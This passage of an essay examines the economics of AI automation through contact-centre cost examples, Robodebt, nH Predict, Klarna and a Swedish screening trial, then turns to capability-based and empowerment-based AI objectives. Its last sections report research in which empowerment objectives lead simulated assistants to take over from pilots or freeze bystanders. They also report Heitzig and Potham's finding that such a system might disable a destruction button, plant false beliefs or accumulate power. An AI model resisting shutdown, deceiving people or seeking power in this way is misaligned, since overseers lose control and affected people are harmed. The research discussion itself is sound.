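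The firm bears some of its callers' losses when they ring again or take their business elsewhere. If each additional unsettled problem cost the firm more than 18.33 dollars in this way, AI alone would be a bad purchase even counting only the firm's own costs. A shop with many competitors might lose that much, but a benefits agency won't, because its callers can't go anywhere else.

### People who had no service before

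The best reply to this calculation is that many people would not get help from a human anyway. Suppose a debt charity has 6,000 dollars and 12,000 people need advice. It can pay for 1,000 conversations with staff, which settle 900 problems, or 12,000 conversations with AI, which settle 7,200. For somebody who would otherwise get no help, a 50-cent AI conversation is worth 12 dollars on average, provided that a failed attempt does no harm. The roughly 25 million calls to the Social Security Administration that ended without service suggest that this group can be large.

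The same system at the same price can be a loss for people who used to reach a person and a large gain for people who reached nobody. The charity should still check what happens when the advice is wrong, since bad advice about a debt can cost far more than 20 dollars. The argument also fails if the charity's funders use the cheap line to justify closing the other one.

### So-so automation and the Turing Trap

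The calculation so far has left out the firm's employees. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, with two effects on the demand for labour:

effect of automation = productivity effect + displacement effect

Automation reduces demand for workers by taking over their tasks (the displacement effect), but it also lowers costs, which raises demand for the work people still do (the productivity effect). The productivity effect is larger when the machine saves more money. Suppose one machine does a $6 task for $5.80, and another does it equally well for $0.50. Both replace $6 worth of human work, but the first saves only $0.20, while the second saves $5.50. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the first "so-so technologies" and think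 they threaten workers more than brilliant ones do.

One of their examples is automated customer service, though they cite only its reputation for low quality and give no data. The AI line in the table looks brilliant on the firm's books because it saves 92 percent of the cost, but it looks worse than so-so once callers' time is counted. A manager who sees only the firm's costs can't tell a brilliant technology from one that is worse than so-so.

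New tasks for people can make up for the ones they lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced US demand for labour by about 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent. They infer both effects from changes in workers' share of each industry's income that wages and the price of capital can't explain, so the estimates may also reflect other causes of a falling share, such as less competition between firms.

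In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) contrasts automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person, with augmentation, in which it helps a person do the task. Workers can insist on a share of what a firm earns while it still needs them, but once it doesn't, they depend on whoever controls the machines and have little power to change that. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by how well they imitate people.

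He argues that three groups have too much reason to automate:

- Researchers know that copying a human skill is possible, because people already have it.
- Managers can swap a machine into one existing task and easily measure what they save. Labour is also the largest item in most companies' budgets.
- Policy-makers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

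Brynjolfsson also thinks automation is the less valuable choice in the long run. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure, clay pots and carts, but no modern medicine.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have hardly tested it. It also asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept it in factories. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop rather than replacing its cashiers with robots. Customers gained a great deal, but a bookseller who lost her job could fairly call it automation. Brynjolfsson concedes that the line can be hard to draw in practice, which is partly why he prefers general measures, such as training and tax changes, to rules about particular technologies.

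### Recent evidence on jobs and productivity

AI can make call-centre staff more productive. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at one company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 15 percent. Newer agents gained the most.

The evidence on jobs is more mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that AI saved users about 3 percent of their time, with effects on pay and hours close to zero.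 *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though on average the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

These findings are compatible, because a firm that stops hiring beginners may hardly change its total employment at first. But the figures are from 2024 and 2025 and describe older systems, so they can't rule out that models that finish a day's work on their own could have much larger effects.

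### What designers and their employers call efficient

Employees often know about costs that the buyer overlooks when calculating the value of an AI system. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held workshops between May and July 2025 with 15 people who design software or study how people use it. The participants worked through imagined cases of an employer introducing AI, and all but one also gave an interview.

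Most of them used AI mainly to save time, and one said it made them "10 times better". But they also counted the time they spent on failed attempts and checking for errors, which formal assessments often left out. A design intern worried about skills she no longer practised. A product designer who had automated much of his work feared his managers would conclude they could replace him.

Participants said company leaders judged AI by productivity and cost savings. Evaluations often tracked how many people had signed up for a tool, which doesn't show whether the work improved. One senior designer had noticed colleagues accepting an AI answer to avoid arguing about a design. A manager might record this as a faster decision, but she thought the arguments had made the designs better.

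The same product designer, who had submitted computer code without knowing how to program, predicted that AI would soon replace junior engineers. If he is right, AI that augments his work would also automate theirs.

The workshops had only fifteen participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't show how common these disagreements are. Only a few participants were managers, so the account of employers' views comes mostly from employees. The workshops are more useful as a list of what a buyer should ask about. One participant suggested going further and giving workers control over what gets measured.

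### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government introduced an automated search for people who had been overpaid benefits, which became known as Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that officials expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and that staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. Under Robodebt the government sent more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.

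People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system compared the two by dividing the yearly total by 26 and treating the result as the person's pay in every fortnight. If that figure was more than the person had reported, the department asked them to prove their report was right and demanded money if they couldn't.

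Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. To prove otherwise, she might have to find payslips from years earlier, because the checks went back to 2010. The department saved time partly by leaving the checking to people like her.

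A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes its finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the inquiry considered removing people from the process a key factor in the harm. The government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

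Robodebt also failed to save money. The inquiry estimated that the scheme cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million, as quoted in the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. This brings the loss to about A$1.04 billion, not counting the time and distress of the people the government pursued.

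### A prediction of how long patients need care

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families accuse the largest US health insurer of using a tool called nH Predict to cut off care. The tool uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving the hospital. The families allege that the insurer stopped paying on the predicted date even when doctors disagreed, and that managers pressed employees to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide what to cover.

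The complaint also alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. The first figure doesn't prove that 90 percent of all denials were wrong, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if both figures are right, the insurer would have to reverse only about two of every 1,000 denials. A wrong denial would then cost the insurer almost nothing on average, however much it harmed the patient.

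In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims that the insurer broke its contracts. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true. A US Senate subcommittee's *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, but it doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the increase.

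### Two reversals in customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents, and settling requests in under two minutes, down from eleven. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna moved towards the last column of the table, recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, while continuing to use AI. Later in 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

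In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union disputed this, saying calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and answering phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs had not been redundant, and let the employees stay.

### Breast screening in Sweden

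AI can also save labour and improve the result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each breast X-ray, as is normal. In the other, an AI system estimated the risk in each image and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

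Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. Some of the additional cancers found might never have harmed anyone, but the trial was too short to determine this.

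The researchers measured success mainly by how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings, which screening is meant to prevent. The fall in workload alone would not have been enough. This was safer than using cost as a proxy for illness, as the hospital algorithm did. A radiologist still looked at every image.

### How much of the harm came from the metric?

If Robodebt had used people's real fortnightly pay, the same savings target would have led mostly to genuine debts. The false debts came from averaging income, which was bad execution, and the scheme went ahead because people broke or evaded the law. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four of corruption.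 One of the two had misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.

The savings target still mattered. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, notes the commissioner's surprise at how far officials went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The target gave officials a reason not to look closely at the averaging, and it did not count the hours that recipients spent defending themselves. But an honest calculation of savings would also have counted against the scheme, so a defender of efficiency can fairly say that Robodebt was a failure to measure efficiency.

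The Commonwealth Bank's mistake was also one of execution, since it misjudged how many staff it needed. Klarna's mistake was closer to a fault in the metric, by its chief executive's account. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, the metric and the law both contributed, because managers judged employees by a predicted date instead of the patient's recovery, and appealing was too difficult for most patients to attempt.

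The imaginary firm in the table is the clearest case because its figures are accurate, nobody lies and it breaks no law, but its customers still lose more than it gains. Better execution would help only if the AI system resolved a larger share of problems.

Stronger laws can limit the damage whichever metric is used. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, published rules and algorithms, a body to audit such systems, and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

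### Whether competition leaves employers a choice

Market pressure could produce similar results even if every employer valued people highly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does most work more cheaply, people lose their wages and much of the influence they have through spending and striking. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

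In their account, firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. AI systems can work without rest, and a firm can copy them for the price of computing power. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply only to human workers. People who expect automation also invest less in skills, which makes automation more attractive when it arrives. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. All of this can happen even if no one thinks slow or expensive people are defective, because an employer who admires her staff still has to match her competitors' prices.

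The strength of this pressure depends on what customers know about the service. In the contact-centre example, the human line settles 30 more problems per 100 callers than AI alone. This is worth 6 dollars per caller and costs only 5.50 dollars more, so customers who knew this in advance and paid for the service themselves would choose the human line. Competition favours the AI line if customers can't judge the help before they need it, or if somebody else chooses for them. Once the AI system settles more than 62.5 percent of problems, even well-informed customers would choose it and be better off, but the people who used to answer the phones would still lose their pay.

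The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that everyone would lose power. People would still own the machines, so they would receive the income, which governments could tax. The more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all the power, unless the AI systems pursue aims their owners don't share. The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI that reliably serves human interests could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but much less reassuring for a call-centre worker with no shares, who would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government that no longer needed her taxes.

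Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include the pressures that speed automation up but leave out those that slow it down, such as political conflict and organised resistance. The cases above include both kinds of pressure. Robodebt's victims won in court, but only after the scheme had run for more than four years. The Commonwealth Bank dropped its job cuts within weeks, because the union could point out that customers were still calling and staff were needed to answer. That argument would be much harder to make if AI could answer all the calls well.

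## What would the capability approach measure instead, and can it guide an AI objective?

The cost targets in these cases measure how much an organisation saves and produces. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum would instead measure what people are able to do and be. Governments and economists have long used their theory, the capability approach, to judge development policy. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI, and a few have tried to turn similar ideas into an objective.

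### Resources and what people can do with them

Sen introduced the capability approach in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and developed it in *Development as Freedom* (1999). He rejected welfarism, and he also thought it was a mistake to judge people's lives by what they own, since a wheelchair user and a runner can do very different things with the same income.

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) explains the main terms. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well fed or taking part in a strike. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Conversion factors, such as personal skills, social norms and climate, determine what someone can do with a given resource. A bicycle helps its owner get around in the Netherlands,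 which has cycle paths, but is not much use in a desert.

Time works the same way. Suppose a doctor has 100 minutes and ten patients. Eight of them need 7.5 minutes each to describe their symptoms and understand the treatment. The other two speak slowly after a stroke and need 20 minutes each.

| How the doctor uses the 100 minutes | Quick patients who finish | Slow patients who finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
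| Ten minutes for everyone | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Quick patients only, with five more from the waiting list | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| As long as each patient needs | 8 | 2 | 10 |

If every patient gets ten minutes, two go home without knowing how to take their medicine, even though the equal split looks fair. A manager who wanted the most finished consultations per hour would have the doctor stop seeing those two, because the doctor could see two or three quick patients in the time one of them needs. Someone who cared about capabilities would give them more time because they are slower.

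This has a drawback, since the five people on the waiting list need a doctor too. But the clinic can also change the conversion factors. If the slow patients could write down their symptoms at home, they might need only 12 minutes each, which would leave time for two more people.

### Who writes the list

Some capabilities matter more than others, and some, such as the ability to become a hitman, aren't worth promoting at all. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum lists ten that she considers central: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks a government must secure a minimum level of all ten for every citizen, so extra health care doesn't make up for having no say in one's own life. People remain free not to use a capability, so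 someone who can rest may still choose to work every weekend.

One objection is that Nussbaum has no special authority to write the list. She presents it as open to revision, but as Ratti and Graves point out, it isn't clear where the minimums lie. Sen declined to fix a list and preferred to leave the choice to public discussion, but the people who most need protection may find it hardest to take part. These problems are smaller for a system with a narrow job. The designers of a clinic's booking software can concentrate on whether patients get treatment and understand their choices, and they can ask patients about both.

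### A formal model of freedom

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a mathematical model, based on Sen's notation. A person's functionings are

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the person's resources, c for personal characteristics such as eyesight or the ability to read, and s for social conditions such as bus routes and customs. The function f is one way of using the resources, and the person can choose among several. The person can often exchange some resources for others, but can't change c or s at the moment of choice. The freedom set Q contains every combination of functionings the person could reach through these choices.

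The model defines two subsets of Q. The first, Q*, contains the lives that meet the minimum for every basic capability. The second contains the lives that are best by the person's own considered values. A life belongs to the second set unless another available life is at least as good in every respect the person cares about and better in at least one. A quiet life of writing and a busy one with grandchildren can both belong to it, because the person doesn't have to put them on a single scale.

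London and Heidari then give two conditions that any dealing with a person must meet to be morally permissible:

- If the person could live above all the minimums before, that must still be possible afterwards.
- For each of the person's best available lives, there must still be one at least as good by the person's own values.

A system can meet both of these conditions and still be useless, because they only rule out serious wrongs. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds an option that hardly matters, such as starting music by voice instead of by phone. They call a benefit meaningful if it improves someone's basic capabilities, especially by lifting the person above a minimum, or if it improves the best lives open to that person without making any of them worse.

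### An AI aid for an older woman

One of London and Heidari's examples is an older person whose memory is getting worse and who finds it hard to plan meals. An AI system could suggest dishes within a budget, keep track of what is in the cupboard and help with each step of the cooking.

Suppose a woman of 82 loves cooking dinner for friends. The council pays a helper to shop and cook with her, then finds that delivering ready meals would cost half as much. The meals are nutritious and she still sees people at her club, so she stays above every minimum and the first condition holds. The second fails, because her dinners were part of the best life open to her and nothing as good replaces them. The cooking aid might pass if it let her go on giving dinners. Her neighbour, who has always hated cooking, would lose nothing by switching to ready meals. Cost per meal is the same for both women, so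 it can't show this difference.

Now suppose her son installs a system that reports her movements to him. He cares most about her safety, but she cares more about her privacy. London and Heidari would call this unjustified paternalism, meaning he interferes for her own good without sufficient reason. It would be coercion if he threatened to stop helping her unless she agreed, and deception if he hid what the system recorded.

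They do allow some paternalism. If a friend is about to board the wrong train, you may pull her back, because you know where she wants to go, she has made a mistake, there is no time to explain, and pulling her back does her little harm. The son can't use this defence, because he has plenty of time to ask his mother what she wants. The mother could, however, decide to install software that blocks scam calls, knowing that she might believe one in a weak moment. The software would then overrule her later choice because of one she made earlier.

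The model has some gaps. The first condition is easy to meet, since it allows a person who could have lived in a hundred acceptable ways to be left with one. The second is very strict. If two people both need the last place in a care home to live as they most want, giving it to either leaves the other with something worse. London and Heidari leave whose claim comes first to a theory of justice. They also let the minimums vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level. That is realistic, but an official trying to save money could use it to claim that an expensive need is impossible to meet.

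London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They do not currently intend anyone to program it into a machine that checks its own compliance. This seems wise, since a developer would need to know each user's considered values to compute the second condition.

### Looking for conversion factors in a design

Ratti and Graves propose a more practical use, in which auditors ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from an AI system and how its design and data account for them. The developers of the hospital algorithm that predicted spending, for example, in effect assumed that every patient could get care equally easily.

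Their main example is an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the patients from medical records. Several ordinary technical decisions could exclude people who need the meals:

- The designers may assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave.
- They may leave out scanned paper records because these contain more errors, and so lose patients from poorer areas.
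- They may treat every missing blood test alike, though one patient had no transport to the clinic and another tests herself at home.

Patients also have to want to eat the food, so the company would need to consider both their blood sugar and what they can and will do.

In the proposed audit, developers first document how they built the system. Software then marks the passages that involve conversion factors, ethicists or social scientists examine them, and everyone meets to discuss changes. Ratti and Graves did not carry out such an audit, so it is unclear whether it would find faults that other methods miss. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health, without using a theory of capabilities. The questions about freezers and transport would be most useful before a company has results to compare.

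### Options that nobody takes

An auditor can find out who has a freezer, but it is much harder to observe what people could have done and didn't. For example, a record of meals eaten would look the same for someone who fasts and someone who starves.

Even the best-known measure inspired by Sen's work has this problem. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. The first two are mostly achievements and the third is a resource, so none of them directly measures freedom. The programme's *Human Development Report 2025* argues that AI's effect on people's lives depends on the choices societies make, and recommends using AI to complement people's work rather than replace it. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but much too general to serve as a reward function. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti,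 2025) describes an earlier United Nations plan that breaks the task into infrastructure, data, human capabilities, and laws and policies.

Unused options can be studied indirectly. An organisation can offer an option and count who takes it, or ask people who didn't take it why not. If a phone company says callers are free to ask for a person, an investigator can ring up and try. If reaching one takes 40 minutes and four menus, callers have little real freedom to speak to a person.

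### Minimums and weights

An objective can protect a capability by giving it a minimum or by giving it a weight in a sum. Suppose a council has to choose an AI system to run its home-care service. System A saves 10 units of money and leaves each client with 2 units of human contact a week. System B saves 6 and leaves 5. If the council adds the two figures, A wins by 12 to 11. If it requires at least 4 units of contact, B is the only choice. The council could also arrive at B by giving contact a weight w. B then wins if

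6 + 5w > 10 + 2w

which is true when w is more than 4/3.

A minimum and a high enough weight lead to the same choice here, but they lead to different choices when two more systems are on offer and the weight is 2.

| System | Money saved | Human contact | Weighted sum | Meets the minimum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 14 | No |
| B | 6 | 5 | 16 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | No |
| D | 7 | 4 | 15 | Yes |

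C scores best on the weighted sum, although its clients never see anyone. A large enough saving can make up for any loss of contact, whatever the weight. The minimum rules out C no matter how much it saves. But if the council then looks only at savings, it will choose D over B and give up a unit of contact for one unit of money. The council could avoid both problems by applying the minimum first and then the weighted sum, which would select B.

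Minimums also cost money, so efficiency matters. Suppose a council has 12,000 dollars a week for 150 housebound people, and each needs two hours of company to reach the minimum. If its carers earn 40 dollars an hour and spend a third of their time on notes, like the carer in the earlier example, the minimum costs 120 dollars a person and the council can provide it to 100 people. With the note-writing software, it costs 80 dollars a person and the council can provide it to all 150. The council needs an efficiency metric to notice this difference, and the 50 people who were going without gain the most from it.

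People with expensive needs are the hardest cases. If one client needs a specialist carer at 1,200 dollars a week, the same money would bring 15 others up to the minimum. A council trying to bring as many people as possible up to the minimum would leave that client until last, much as the clinic manager left out the slow patients. Nussbaum doesn't think a gain in one central capability can cancel a shortfall in another, and she calls it a tragic choice when a government can't secure them all. Her view gives the council a good reason to seek a bigger budget, but it doesn't help the council decide what to do this week.

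### Training AI to widen people's options

Some researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build a person's freedom into the objective itself. They use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is what the person does, and S′ is the situation that results. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is roughly how much you learn about the result from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. If someone can choose among four doors that lead to four different rooms, empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions can identify any one of the four. Empowerment is zero if all the doors lead to the same room.

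Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added this to an assistant's reward:

R = R(original) + c × E(human)

The number c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. The assistant doesn't need to infer the person's goals, which is useful because such inferences are often wrong.

The first test used a simple grid, where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that treated every square as a possible goal and tried to guess the right one succeeded in 50 percent of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time. But when the guessing assistant had only two goals to consider and one was right, it also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps compared with 4.8 for the empowerment assistant.

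Twenty people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI co-pilot. They succeeded 17 percent of the time with an ordinary co-pilot and 33 percent of the time with one whose reward included a rough estimate of empowerment. If the reward gave empowerment too much weight, the co-pilot took over and hovered, which kept the craft under control even though the pilots wanted to land.

This is a general problem with maximising options, because people often want to give up some options for something they value more. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child and then have fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that tried to maximise their options might discourage them from having children. The paper also introduces a way to estimate empowerment that works in more crowded grids, where Du and colleagues' method did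 worse than moving blocks at random, but it did not test this method with real people.

### Programming and conversation

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code as a programmer types. They reasoned that typing predictable code is a poor use of a programmer's freedom, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when there is a real decision to make. They took programs that a language model had written in place of a human programmer, cut each one off at a random point, and trained the assistant to continue it for i* tokens:

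i* = the largest i for which −log p(next i tokens) < η

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to the next i tokens, and η sets the cut-off. Suppose the combined probability must be above 50 percent, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 68 percent, but adding the fourth reduces it to 27 percent, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

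The method nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems compared with a more conventionally trained assistant. In a study of 18 people, 78 percent said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained one. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the untrained one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were fewer and about half as long, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. All the tasks were competition problems, which differ from most programming at work.

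The method assumes that people don't mind giving up predictable work. That may be true of routine code, but the 82-year-old cook's stirring is also very predictable, and she would not want an assistant to do it for her.

Chatbots can also reduce people's capabilities by doing too much for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests where a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer. A model scores well if it explains what the student needs to know and leaves the last step to the student. A complete answer would be quicker but would score badly. Withholding it isn't paternalistic, because the student asked to do the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found that severe disempowerment was rare, but that potentially disempowering exchanges still happen thousands of times a day. It suggests that training assistants to please users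 in the short term may encourage such behaviour.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that gives its user more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by guessing the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence than it did with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

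| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Guessing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stayed on the spot the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because that wouldn't help the user. The assistants that guessed goals often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. These results show that an objective can lead to harm to other people simply by leaving them out. The worlds are tiny and artificial, so the percentages don't measure how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

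Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. In 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour, so this objective has the same problem of choosing weights that troubled the welfare economists.

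### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that deals with many people at once and draws directly on Sen. For each goal a person might have, they calculate C, the chance that the person will achieve it, reduced for any delay. With the setting they prefer, the person's effective number of goals is the sum of the squares:

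N = C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …

Squaring gives more credit for reliable options. Four goals that a person can each achieve half the time count as one, the same as a single certain goal. The power of a whole group is then

P = −log₂(1/N₁^ξ + 1/N₂^ξ + …)

with one term for each person. The number ξ determines how strongly the measure protects people who have little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have two sure options each. The terms in the brackets add up to 1, so P is zero. If one person loses an option and the other gains a million, the sum rises slightly above 1 and P falls. No gain to the second person, however large, can make up for the first person's loss.

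This is a compromise between a weight and a minimum. Gains and losses can still offset each other, but each option counts for more when a person has fewer of them.

It also gives slow people more help, as the doctor did in the last row of the first table. Suppose each step of delay reduces C by 1 percent, and two people can each achieve four goals. One needs 10 steps to reach any of them and the other needs 50. Their effective numbers of goals are about 3.3 and 1.5. Giving the slower person a fifth goal would reduce the sum in the brackets more than twice as much as giving the faster person one, even though the slower person would take five times as long to reach it.

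An AI system with this objective would also have a reason to check with people before acting. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and the system does best by asking for confirmation once. Asking delays the action but reduces the risk of carrying out a mistaken order. They also propose that the system favour actions that increase human power without maximising it completely, since any measure of that power will miss something important.

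The proposal is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham discuss some worrying implications. The system would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them cooperate. It could also gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else. Heitzig and Potham plan experiments and call for independent researchers to look for further failures.

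A more basic difficulty is that the measure doesn't distinguish important goals from trivial ones. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately, partly because a list of fundamental capabilities like Nussbaum's is hard to compile. But somebody still has to decide which goals to include and how finely to divide them. Suppose the developers count each television channel as a goal, and going outdoors as one more. A woman who gained two channels but could no longer go outdoors would then count as having more power than before. The developers could prevent this by setting a minimum for going outdoors, but they would first have to decide that it matters more than television.
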